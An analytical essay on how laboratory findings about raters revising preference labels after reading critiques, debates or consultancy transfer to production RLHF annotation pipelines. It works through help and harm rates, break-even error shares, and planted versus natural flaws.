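# Carrying Results on How Raters Respond to Critiques from the Laboratory to Production Preference Annotation

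## How preference labels are made and what critique experiments measure

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label. The companies use tens of thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as the raters would. They then use its scores to train the assistant. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

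Preference labeling depends on raters noticing what is wrong with an answer, and they often miss things, especially in long or technical text. One proposed remedy is to show the rater a critique, which is a text by a person or a model that points out alleged flaws in the answer and may be right or wrong. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how people respond to critiques and similar arguments, but most labels that train deployed models come from production pipelines, where paid raters work through large volumes of comparisons on a schedule.

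### From a prompt to a trained assistant

Suppose a user pastes in a lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give. Answer A is fluent and gives thirty days. Answer B is clumsier and gives sixty, which is the figure in the lease.

The developer usually buys raters' judgments from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters, after the two have agreed on written instructions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts data collection among the most opaque parts of the process, and knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. The best public record is probably *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an NVIDIA dataset of just over 40,000 comparisons. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators. Three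 to five annotators independently rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the web but not use language-model tools, so using a model-written critique would have broken the project's rules.

Several judgments must then be combined into one label. Wang and colleagues discarded any pair that an annotator had marked as having no valid answer, kept the three scores that agreed most, dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. If two raters slightly prefer the fluent lease answer (−1 and −1) and one slightly prefers the correct one (+1), the average is −0.33, which rounds to zero. That is a tie, and ties were not used to train the reward model. If one of the two mistaken raters then finds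 the sixty-day clause and switches to +1, the average becomes +0.33, which also rounds to zero, so the correction does not change the training data. The pair enters training, with the correct answer preferred, only if the other mistaken rater switches too.

Labels can also lose information about the strength of a preference. Lambert notes that developers often collect graded preferences and then reduce them to "chosen" or "rejected". In such a pipeline, a critique that moves a rater from "much better" to "slightly better" does not change the reward model's training data. A "chosen" label also means only that the answer was judged better than the one alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

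The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. The model gives each answer a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two, so an answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Lambert derives the working form by writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can then be any number, positive or negative. Dividing through by A's strength gives

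$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

The probability that a rater prefers answer A depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one point in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer labeled as chosen. If the reward model already scores the thirty-day answer one point higher, a label favoring that answer gives a penalty of 0.31 and widens the gap a little. A label favoring the sixty-day answer gives a penalty of 1.31 and pushes the gap in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as strongly. A wrong label therefore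 trains the reward model toward the wrong answer, and correcting the label trains it toward the right one.

The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No rater needs to look at these answers. If enough labels favored fluent prose over the right number of days, the assistant will drift toward fluent prose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about labelers who reward confident wrong answers. It describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, which are less reliable than ground truth.

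### The same comparison in a critique experiment

In a study, a participant is given the lease question, reads both answers and picks A, which is the first label. The participant then reads in a critique that the lease requires sixty days and answer A gives thirty, looks at the answers again and picks B, which is the final label. The experimenter knows what the lease requires and checks both labels against the right answer.

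That check is needed because a participant can go from wrong to right, go from right to wrong, or keep a right or wrong label, and a count of changed labels doesn't separate corrections from new errors. Critiques can also be false. If the critique had wrongly given the figure as thirty days, a participant who started with B might have abandoned a correct label. Over-reliance means following an AI assistant into an error one would not have made alone, and an experiment can detect it only if someone knows the right answer.

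The design predates today's chatbots. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier system, MicroTalk, in which online workers answered a question, justified the answer, read another worker's counterargument and then reconsidered. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a recent version. Participants put a probability on their first answer to a two-option question, questioned a language model about it and then revised. Half of them also read model-written arguments for both options before the conversation. This experiment tests a mixture of argument and dialogue rather than critiques alone, but it has the same basic structure of a first answer, new text, a second answer and a known truth.

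### Finding flaws, writing critiques and changing labels

The claim that critiques "help raters" can mean three things. Raters may have found more flaws, which an experimenter measures by counting the valid problems they list. They may have written better critiques of their own, which other people grade for completeness and false alarms. Or they may have changed labels correctly, and measuring that requires a first label, a final label and a known answer. Only the third is updating in the sense that matters for a preference dataset.

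These can differ because a real flaw does not always decide the comparison. Both answers may share it, or the rater may already prefer the answer without it. If a critique notes that the thirty-day answer is also wordy, a rater who has already chosen B learns of another flaw but has no reason to switch.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI showed labelers model-written critiques of summaries. These labelers found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. They also gave model-written summaries lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from labelers without critiques. The lower ratings are an improvement only if the summaries deserved them. Different people worked with and without critiques, so nobody in the experiment revised a label after seeing one.

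The same team had earlier tested critiques on comparisons, the task that produces preference labels. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while model-written critiques produced small gains that could have been noise. The team dropped the setup because it needed much more labeling to show any effect. The experiment therefore leaves open whether model-written critiques help on comparisons.

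The accuracy measure was also weak. It was based on agreement with a panel of five unassisted people, so a rater who correctly acted on a flaw the panel had missed would be marked down. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) measured bugs caught and the quality of critiques. They explicitly assume, without testing it, that catching more bugs leads to a better-trained model.

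### How the two settings differ

Recchia and colleagues' study is fairly typical of laboratory conditions. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a participant recruitment website, and paid each £18.16 for roughly an hour. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban, and spent about seven minutes on each. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four. Other experimenters use planted flaws, which are errors someone adds to an answer on purpose. The flaws in a production pipeline are natural, meaning that the model makes them unprompted, and no experimenter sets their rate.

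Pipeline conditions are harder to establish, and much of the evidence comes from workers and journalists. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports median pay of $15 an hour. Among respondents who were given an estimated time per task, more than half thought it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The sample is small, and the survey covers other data work besides preference rating. Pay also varies widely. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US physicians who evaluate AI answers and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

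Raters can face opposite time pressures in the laboratory and in production. Recchia and colleagues excluded participants who averaged under two minutes a question. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project in which the client cut the time allowed per task partway through, and work that ran over went unpaid.

The instructions given to raters also change. The contractor GlobalLogic used to let raters of Google's Gemini skip prompts outside their expertise, but Android Authority reports that the company later told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. In 2023, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters of Gemini's predecessor Bard sometimes had three minutes per answer and were told in some guidelines that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary.

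The table compares typical conditions, though individual studies and vendors vary. An auditor is a senior rater who checks other raters' work and can send it back. Gold items have a trusted expert label and are mixed in unmarked to measure raters' accuracy.

| | Laboratory experiment | Production pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Source of flaws | Planted flaws, or model errors at a rate the experimenter sets | Natural flaws, at whatever rate the current model makes them |
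| Raters | Volunteers for one study, often outside their own field | Vendor staff and contractors, from generalists to physicians |
| Time | Several minutes an item; hasty participants may be out | Often a target time per task; overruns can cost pay |
| Pay | A set fee for the session, sometimes with a bonus | Varies by country, credential and project, and can fall |
| Audits | Comprehension questions and exclusion rules | Automated checks, auditors, filters for outlying labels |
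| Duration | Usually one session | Weekly batches over weeks or months |
| Instructions | Fixed for the study | Open to revision while work goes on |
| Right answer | Known for every item | Known for gold items, seldom for the rest |

Lambert writes that a smaller contract, around $500,000, typically involves six weeks of deliveries, and that the first weeks are spent mostly on calibration.

### Why a sound result can fail to carry over

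When an experimenter randomly assigns participants to see a critique or not, the groups differ only in whether they saw it, so the critique accounts for any difference in their final labels beyond chance. The effect may be larger or smaller with other items, other raters or a shorter time limit.

The mix of items in a test can change the average benefit of assistance, even if the benefit on each kind of item stays the same. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items where the AI was right. On the 76 items where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The average gain was about 10 points. With the same two gains, the average would be about 16 points if the AI were right on 90% of items and 6.5 points if it were right on 10%. The AI was assisting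 with answers and the items were hard, so these figures do not transfer to critiques, but the average effect of critiques can depend on the mix of items in the same way.

The effect of a critique also depends on how accurate raters are without it. Recchia and colleagues' participants were right 55% of the time before any help, barely better than chance. A property lawyer judging the lease question would presumably start much higher. The lawyer would have fewer wrong labels to correct and more right ones that a critique could change, so a critique that helped those participants could make the lawyer less accurate.

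Checking a critique also takes time. To use the lease critique properly, a rater has to find the clause. Seven minutes is probably enough for that, but three may not be, particularly if pay stops when the time runs out. A rater who is short of time can accept the critique unread or ignore it, and both are quicker than checking. A rater working outside their field may be unable to check it however much time they have. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the further possibility that, on long contracts, a rater's own state may shift during the work, distort the labels and affect the reward model. A single one-hour session is poorly suited to detecting such a shift.

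What worries me less than any one of these differences is their number; the missing answer key is the serious one.

A false critique that misleads people lowers measured accuracy in the laboratory, but in a pipeline it can look like an improvement because it can make raters agree more. Suppose a false critique persuades all three raters that the tenant owes thirty days' notice. Their scores would then agree closely, so a filter like the one Wang and colleagues used would keep the pair, and the wrong answer would go into training as a unanimous choice.

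## Writing a laboratory result as rates of helpful and harmful revision

With an answer key, three numbers are enough to describe how raters respond to critiques. The first-label error share, *e*, is the share of items whose first label is wrong. The help rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong labels that raters correct after reading the critique. The harm rate, *d*, is the share of right first labels that raters change to wrong ones.

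Suppose raters label 1,000 comparisons, with *e* = 0.40, *h* = 0.50 and *d* = 0.10. They start with 400 wrong labels and 600 right ones. After reading the critiques they correct 200 of the 400 and spoil 60 of the 600, so they finish with 740 right labels. Accuracy has gone from 60% to 74%, a gain of 14 points. As a share of all items, corrections come to *e* times *h* and new errors to (1 − *e*) times *d*, which gives

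$$\text{change in accuracy} = e\,h - (1-e)\,d$$

and in this case 0.40 × 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.14.

The denominators are easy to get wrong. Published tables sometimes report revisions as shares of all items, which in the example are 20% corrected and 6% spoiled. These shares depend on *e*, so they change whenever the mix of right and wrong first labels changes, even if raters respond to critiques exactly as before. Dividing the 20% by 0.40 and the 6% by 0.60 recovers *h* and *d*.

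A team can use gold items to measure *e* in its own pipeline before any rater sees a critique. It is much harder to know whether the laboratory values of *h* and *d* will hold there, but the team can treat that question separately.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 92 people choose between two statements on an unfamiliar technical subject, such as US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, and chose again. Of the 54 who started wrong, 19 switched to the right statement, and of the 38 who started right, four switched to the wrong one. The initial error rate *e* was therefore 59%, the helpful revision rate *h* was 35%, and the harmful revision rate *d* was 11%. Accuracy rose by 16 points, from 41.3%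 to 57.6%.

The researchers also sorted participants by a broader belief, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. People with the mistaken broad belief gained 24 points from the debate, and people with the correct one gained 8.5, but there was no real difference in their help rates, which were 36% (13 of 36) and 33% (6 of 18). The misinformed group gained more because *e*, the share of first answers that were wrong, was 80% in that group and 38% in the other. Anyone who applied the 24-point gain to people with misconceptions in another setting would mostly be assuming the same *e* there.

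The value of *e* in that experiment does not indicate its value in a production pipeline, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements so that roughly half of non-experts would start out wrong. Where one belief group was too large, they also removed participants from it at random.

### Why the share of changed minds does not carry over

Reports on critique experiments often lead with the share of people who changed their minds. In the worked example that share is 26%, made up of 200 corrections and 60 new errors. If *e* stays at 0.40 but *h* is 0.20 and *d* is 0.30, raters correct 80 labels and introduce 180 errors. Again 26% of labels change, but this time accuracy falls by 10 points.

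Carro and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, while the participant asks it questions. Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, 42.5% against 25%, and accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The initial error rate *e* was 49%, the help rate *h* was 41% and the harm rate *d* was 44%. The help rate was higher than in the debate, so a write-up that counted only corrections would have favored the worse procedure. Participants' confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

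*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern a year earlier, with different people, a different model and a different subject. Its 68 participants, half of them skeptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease. Depending on the group, they changed 35% to 38% of their answers with consultancy and 24% to 28% with debate, over 448 sessions of each. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate.

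The share of changed minds becomes useful once a paper also reports accuracy before and after. Call the share *s* and the change in accuracy Δ. If each question has only two possible answers, every switch is either a correction or a new error, so corrections make up (*s* + Δ)/2 of all items and new errors (*s* − Δ)/2. Dividing by the right denominators gives

$$h = \frac{s + \Delta}{2e}, \qquad d = \frac{s - \Delta}{2(1-e)}$$

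In Rahman and colleagues' debates, *s* is 26% over both groups, which happens to match the invented cases above. With Δ at 6.9 points and *e* at 36.8%, the help rate was 45% and the harm rate 15%. The method fails when there are more than two options, because a rater can move from one wrong answer to another. It also fails when the first and final labels concern different items. In one variant of their debate experiment, Carro and colleagues asked about one claim before the debate and a related claim after it, to see whether a correction to the first would carry over to the second, so the "reversals" they report for that variant are not help and harm rates.

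### One group twice, or two groups once

To measure *h* and *d*, the experimenter must record a rater's label for an item both before and after that rater sees the critique. Comparing an assisted group with an unassisted one gives only the difference between the two groups' averages.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had six labelers per text each list the flaws in one summary of it. The summary was written by a model, by a person in good faith, or by a person trying to mislead, and it came with either eight model-written critiques or none. The people who wrote the misleading summaries had recorded the flaw they planted. Labelers found that flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them.

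The published averages don't establish how many misses the critiques repaired. If critiques never distracted labelers from flaws they would have found alone, they repaired 18 of the 73 points that unassisted labelers missed, or about a quarter. If critiques distracted labelers from a third of the flaws they would otherwise have found, the same net gain of 18 points would require repairing 37% of the misses. Because labelers had no first labels to revise, the experiment yields none of *e*, *h* or *d*.

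The evidence on false alarms is also incomplete. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the points from unassisted labelers valid and 71% of the points from assisted ones. Because assisted labelers listed more points, they also listed more invalid ones, roughly 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23. It is unknown whether any of these invalid points led a labeler to mark down a good summary. The models in this experiment are several generations old, and its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

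MicroTalk, the crowdsourcing system from which Cicero developed, came closer because one group of workers answered twice. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk difficult sentences and asked whether each one implied that a named person had lived in a named place. The task had strict rules, under which holding national office counted as living in the country but working in a city didn't count as living there. One group of 51 workers only answered, and was right 59% of the time. Another 116 workers also justified their answers, read a counter-argument and reconsidered, and their final answers were right 71% of the time.

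The second group gained only 5 of the 12 points after reading the counter-arguments. It was already at 66% before reading any, perhaps because writing a justification made workers think harder or because different workers stayed to the end.

Drapeau and colleagues don't report how many switches went each way in this experiment. From their figures, *e* is 34%, and *h* and *d* must satisfy 0.34*h* − 0.66*d* = 0.05. Very different groups of raters would fit this equation, with help and harm rates of 15% and 0%, 34% and 10%, or 54% and 20%. In an early prototype, almost as many workers had abandoned right answers as had corrected wrong ones, so a harm rate of zero is not a safe assumption.

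A smaller experiment in the same paper hints at what affects these rates. Workers who read counter-arguments by other workers changed 20% of their answers and ended with 71% correct. Those who read counter-arguments written by the researchers changed 46% and ended with 80% correct. About the same fraction of changes were to the right answer in both conditions. If workers also started equally accurate in both, the figures imply that the help rate was about 37% with the workers' arguments and 86% with the researchers', while the harm rate was about 10% and 23%. These estimates are far too uncertain to apply elsewhere, because they are back-calculated from a 9-point difference that might be chance (p = 0.08). They do fit the worry that better-written arguments are also more persuasive when they are wrong.

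For Cicero, Chen and colleagues replaced the single counter-argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On the same kind of sentence, accuracy rose by 16.7 points with the chat and by 6.8 points with their re-run of MicroTalk. Each discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading one counter-argument and reconsidering. These accuracy gains alone don't determine *h* or *d*.

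Their other task does limit both rates to a narrow range, because hardly any errors remained after discussion. Twelve workers solved word puzzles with seven to ten candidate answers each. They were right 66.7% of the time at first and 98.8% after discussion, which is consistent with one wrong answer out of 84. Here *e* is 33%. If the remaining errors were all uncorrected first answers, the help rate was 96%, its lowest possible value. If they were all new errors, the harm rate was just under 2%, its highest possible value.

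We should not expect such rates from a written critique. In the experiment, workers went through about six discussions each, could discuss the same puzzle with several partners, and earned a bonus for holding the right answer at the end of a discussion. The researchers had also checked with expert testers that every puzzle had one best answer.

Results can fail to carry over even between two laboratories. Drapeau and colleagues found that workers who wrote more complex justifications on practice questions gained far more from counter-arguments, going from 63% to 78%. When Chen and colleagues tried filtering workers by this measure in pilot runs on the same type of task, it had little effect and shrank the pool of workers considerably.

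### Raters who commit to an answer first

If raters see the critique with the answers before choosing, there is no first label to correct or spoil, so *h* and *d* are undefined. A team using this setup can still compare accuracy between groups of raters who see critiques and groups who don't.

Asking for a first label may also change how people use an argument. In early trials of MicroTalk, Drapeau and colleagues showed workers arguments for both sides during their first assessment, and the workers were no more likely to answer correctly. Accuracy improved in the version where workers answered first and then saw an objection. The early trials were informal, so they are at most weak evidence. Still, a rate from an answer-first experiment describes a procedure that collects two labels, and a pipeline that collects only one is using a different procedure.

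Rahman and colleagues recorded participants' confidence in their first answers. After a debate, people who had started with low confidence corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 50% for those with moderate confidence and 33% for those with strong confidence. The harm rate did not fall steadily with confidence and was 12%, 20% and 13% for the same groups. A group of more confident raters could therefore have a lower help rate without a lower harm rate. Paid raters who have to defend their labels to an auditor may be even less willing to change them, though no participant in these experiments had an auditor.

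### Right critiques and wrong ones

A single help rate and a single harm rate can still leave the quality of the critiques unclear. With two possible answers, an argument against a label is also an argument for the other answer, so it supports the right answer only when the label is wrong. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned positions to their consultants and reported the results separately by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the participant.

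| Participant's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Participants who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right, so it disagreed | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong, so it agreed | 90 | 18.9% |
| Right | Wrong, so it disagreed | 140 | 50.7% |
| Right | Right, so it agreed | 135 | 10.4% |

People distinguished good objections from bad ones by 24 points, but they also gave up half of their correct answers when a consultant argued against them.

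These four rows can be used to estimate how a better adviser would have affected accuracy. The actual consultants were right about half the time, and overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. If they had been right 90% of the time and participants had responded as they did in each row, the help rate would be 0.9 × 74.7% + 0.1 × 18.9%, or 69%. The harm rate would be 0.1 × 50.7% + 0.9 × 10.4%, or 14%. With *e* at 39%, accuracy would rise by about 18 points.

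So a slightly harmful procedure becomes a very useful one without any change in how people respond to advice. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the adviser errs equally often on items participants got right and items they got wrong. A model and a person may well be misled by the same fluent mistake. The estimate also assumes that people would trust a mostly accurate adviser no more than a random one. If they trusted it more, they would follow it into more of its remaining errors.

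At the opposite extreme, MicroTalk showed workers a counter-argument to whatever they had answered, so workers who answered correctly always saw a wrong argument. A critic that raises no objection to most right labels would expose far fewer of them to harmful revision. An overall *d* from a design like MicroTalk's can therefore overstate the danger in a pipeline with a good critic, and an overall *h* can overstate the benefit of a critic that misses many flaws.

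### The second-look control

People also change their answers because they have read the question again. A second-look control is a condition in which raters reconsider their label without a critique, ideally for as long as the other raters spend reading one. Write *h*₀ and *d*₀ for the help and harm rates in that condition. The part of the gain that the critique itself accounts for is

$$e\,(h - h_0) - (1-e)\,(d - d_0)$$

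In the example with a 14-point gain, raters who reread without a critique might correct 15% of their wrong labels and change 5% of their right ones to wrong ones. Rereading alone would then add 0.40 × 0.15 − 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 points, and the critique would account for the other 11. If rereading accounted for most of the gain, a team could get most of it by asking raters to reread, and wouldn't need a critique model.

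None of the before-and-after experiments above included this control. The closest substitute comes from sessions in which Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for the participant's answer. Participants in those sessions still switched away from 19% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Subtracting those rates leaves about 56 percentage points of help from a right objection and 40 points of harm from a wrong one. The substitute is imperfect because questioning an adviser that agreed with them might have made participants more stubborn than simply rereading would, or more suspicious if its arguments were poor.

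Some evidence from a different kind of task suggests that a second look can have a large effect. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on its strength, clarity and several other qualities. Because the experts are judging critiques, other experts' objections play the role that critiques play elsewhere.

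To test how well ratings before discussion predict ratings after it, four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated part of the set. The experts then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements and revised their ratings. They were told to change a rating only for a reason, never just because others disagreed. On a weighted measure of distance, where 0 means identical scores, the experts' first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 from the average final rating, their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 from it, and GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 from it. First ratings were therefore a decent guide to final ones, though some experts changed theirs considerably.

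Before the discussion, Cooper had also rechecked nearly all of her own ratings. That alone cut her distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. If she ended up about as close as the other experts, the recheck accounted for well over half of her total movement, before anyone had raised an objection. She could consult model-written judgments during the recheck, but reported that they helped little compared with simply looking again. She is one careful expert rating 52 items, not a control group, but I think her result is enough to cast doubt on any before-and-after gain measured without a second-look control.

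### When there is no answer key

Cooper and colleagues' test yields no *e*, *h* or *d*, because nobody knows the true score of a philosophical critique. Cooper and colleagues use the average final rating instead, and each expert's own final rating is part of that average. Experts who talked one another into a shared mistake would therefore appear to have improved. Three large disagreements remained after discussion, including one over how to interpret a text and another over how compelling an intuition was.

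Schaekermann (2018) observes that earlier work on deliberation among crowdworkers, including MicroTalk, mostly assumed that every disagreement has a resolution. Many disagreements over preference comparisons have none. For a pair of poems, or two equally accurate replies that differ in tone, "wrong first label" may have no meaning, and a team should not apply the formula. The team can restrict it to comparisons that depend on a checkable fact, such as the notice period in a lease, but would then need to report what share of its labels come from such comparisons.

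Even a written answer key is worth checking for errors. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from specialist sources and wrote the false ones themselves, without having experts in each field verify them. Where the key is wrong, a helpful revision is counted as harmful and a harmful one as helpful.

Here are the rates that each experiment supports, rounded to whole percentages.

| Experiment | *e* | *h* | *d* |
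|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, critiques of summaries | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Drapeau and colleagues, one counter-argument | 34% | At least 15% | At most 44% |
| Chen and colleagues, chat about sentences | Not stated with the gain | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues, chat about word puzzles | 33% | At least 96% | At most 2% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 37% | 45% | 15% |
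| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 39% | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 59% | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 49% | 41% | 44% |
| Cooper and colleagues, expert discussion | No answer key | No answer key | No answer key |

The debate rows are the most encouraging, but unlike a debate, a critique normally gives the reader only one side. A lone critique that may be wrong is more like consultancy, where the harm rates are two to four times as high as in debate.

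The harm rates are also uncertain. The 11% for debate is four people out of 38, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 25%. Carro and colleagues repeated the same step with two more groups, who labeled, read a debate and labeled again before going on to a group discussion. The help rate stayed about the same, at 34% and 35%, but the harm rate was 11% in one group and 26% (14 people out of 53) in the other. For raters who start out right 70% of the time, a help rate of 35% with the lower harm rate would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points. With the higher harm rate, the debates would lower it by about 8 points.

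## Replacing planted flaws with natural ones

An experimenter who plants flaws chooses which answers contain an error, how serious it is and where it appears. In a production pipeline, these depend on the current model, so *e*, *h* and *d* may each differ from their laboratory values.

### Why experimenters plant flaws

An experimenter who changes sixty days to thirty in a correct reply about the lease knows that the reply is wrong, where it is wrong, and why.

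Saunders and colleagues needed this kind of reference point because, on ordinary summaries, they could not tell a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one. They got it from the deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers had recorded the intended flaw.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained their critic mostly on code that they had contractors deliberately break, a step they call tampering. They say they did not rely on ordinary answers because style influences people who compare critiques, obscure claims are hard to check, and contractors may not notice what a critique has left out. Many ordinary answers also have no serious flaw to find.

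Planting flaws also helps raters agree. When two contractors compared critiques of unmodified, low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data, they often disagreed about which critique was better. They agreed considerably more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. They also agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick.

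Language models have made it easy to plant flaws. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used them to insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 conference papers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used a model to build 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals by adding one methodological flaw, usually changing about 2% of the text. Automated checks screened every pair, yet only 86% of items were valid in a human validation study. About one item in seven therefore has a doubtful answer key, which is a large share when measuring a harm rate of 10%.

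### How the error rate alone can reverse a result

The invented rates used earlier were *h* = 0.50 and *d* = 0.10. With *e* at 0.40, the critiques added 14 points of accuracy. Now give the same critiques to raters whose first labels are wrong only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 comparisons, 100 start wrong and the raters correct 50 of them. The other 900 start right and the raters spoil 90. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%:

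$$0.10 \times 0.50 - 0.90 \times 0.10 = -0.04$$

Only *e* has changed.

The break-even point is the value of *e* at which corrections and new errors cancel out. Setting *eh* equal to (1 − *e*)*d* and collecting the terms in *e* gives

$$e = \frac{d}{h + d}$$

which here is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. Critiques with these rates improve the labels only if more than 17% of first labels are wrong. The break-even depends on the ratio of the two rates, so raters who are twice as responsive to good and bad critiques alike have the same one. When 10% of first labels are wrong, the help rate has to be more than nine times the harm rate. At 5% it has to be more than nineteen times.

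The same calculation, done before rounding, gives break-even points for the experiments that measured both rates.

| Procedure | *h* | *d* | Break-even *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 23% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 40% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 52% |

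Even the debates would lower raters' accuracy if the raters were already right much more than three-quarters of the time. In the group where Carro and colleagues found a harm rate of 26%, the break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 43%.

This is a serious problem for planted-flaw results, because putting a hard flaw into every item, or every second item, raises *e*. A gain measured that way may be real and still become a loss in a pipeline where most first labels are right. It is also the easiest problem to check, since a team can use gold items to measure its own *e* in advance.

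### Why the help and harm rates may change too

The arithmetic above held *h* and *d* fixed, which is probably wrong. Planted flaws differ from natural ones in ways that affect both how well a critic performs and how raters respond to its critiques.

One difference between planted and natural flaws is severity. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues' contractors planted were on average more severe than the natural bugs in the same study. A severe flaw usually decides which response is better, so a rater who preferred the flawed response ought to switch on learning of it. Natural flaws often aren't decisive. When Saunders and colleagues' labelers got help critiquing summaries, the largest increase was in minor criticisms. A rater who switches over a minor criticism may well be abandoning a correct label, which raises *d*.

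The effect of difficulty is harder to predict. Some experimenters make planted flaws unusually hard to find, by asking people to fool a critic or by discarding easy items afterwards. For example, Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a set of models had already solved. Other planted flaws are too easy because the edit is noticeable. People who read 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighboring sentences. A rater can suspect such a passage without understanding what is wrong with it. Teo and colleagues' automated review systems all did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones.

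Natural flaws can also be harder to pinpoint. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared bugs in real student code with bugs a model wrote to imitate them. Annotators took 164 of the 196 imitations for human work and rated them more plausible than the real bugs. But the imitations were mostly clean, single mistakes. Two types, faulty conditions and boundary errors, made up 68% of them, while 28% of the real submissions had errors that fit no named category. Looking natural is therefore a poor test of whether planted flaws are representative.

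A critique can point to a boundary error in one line, and the rater can check that line. If a student has misunderstood the whole exercise, the critique has to explain a problem spread over the program, which takes much longer to check. I expect *h* to be lower for such flaws, and *d* could rise if raters accept explanations they cannot check.

A critic may also be better at finding mistakes from other sources than its own model's. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to flag and correct errors inserted into worked solutions. In multiplication, 10,000 samples from the error generator included between 95% and 99% of each of three models' own errors, digit for digit. Yet one of the models, gemma-3, recognized 83% of the inserted errors and only 20% of the errors that a version of the same model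 had made by itself. On Sudoku, the corresponding rates for another model were 94% and 8%.

The models have around a billion parameters and were checking their own arithmetic, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about a modern critic and no direct evidence about human raters. The drop does show that copying the surface form of natural errors may not be enough. Wu and colleagues think context matters, since a model makes its own errors at the points where it is prone to go wrong. A critic built from the same base model as the assistant could have the same weakness.

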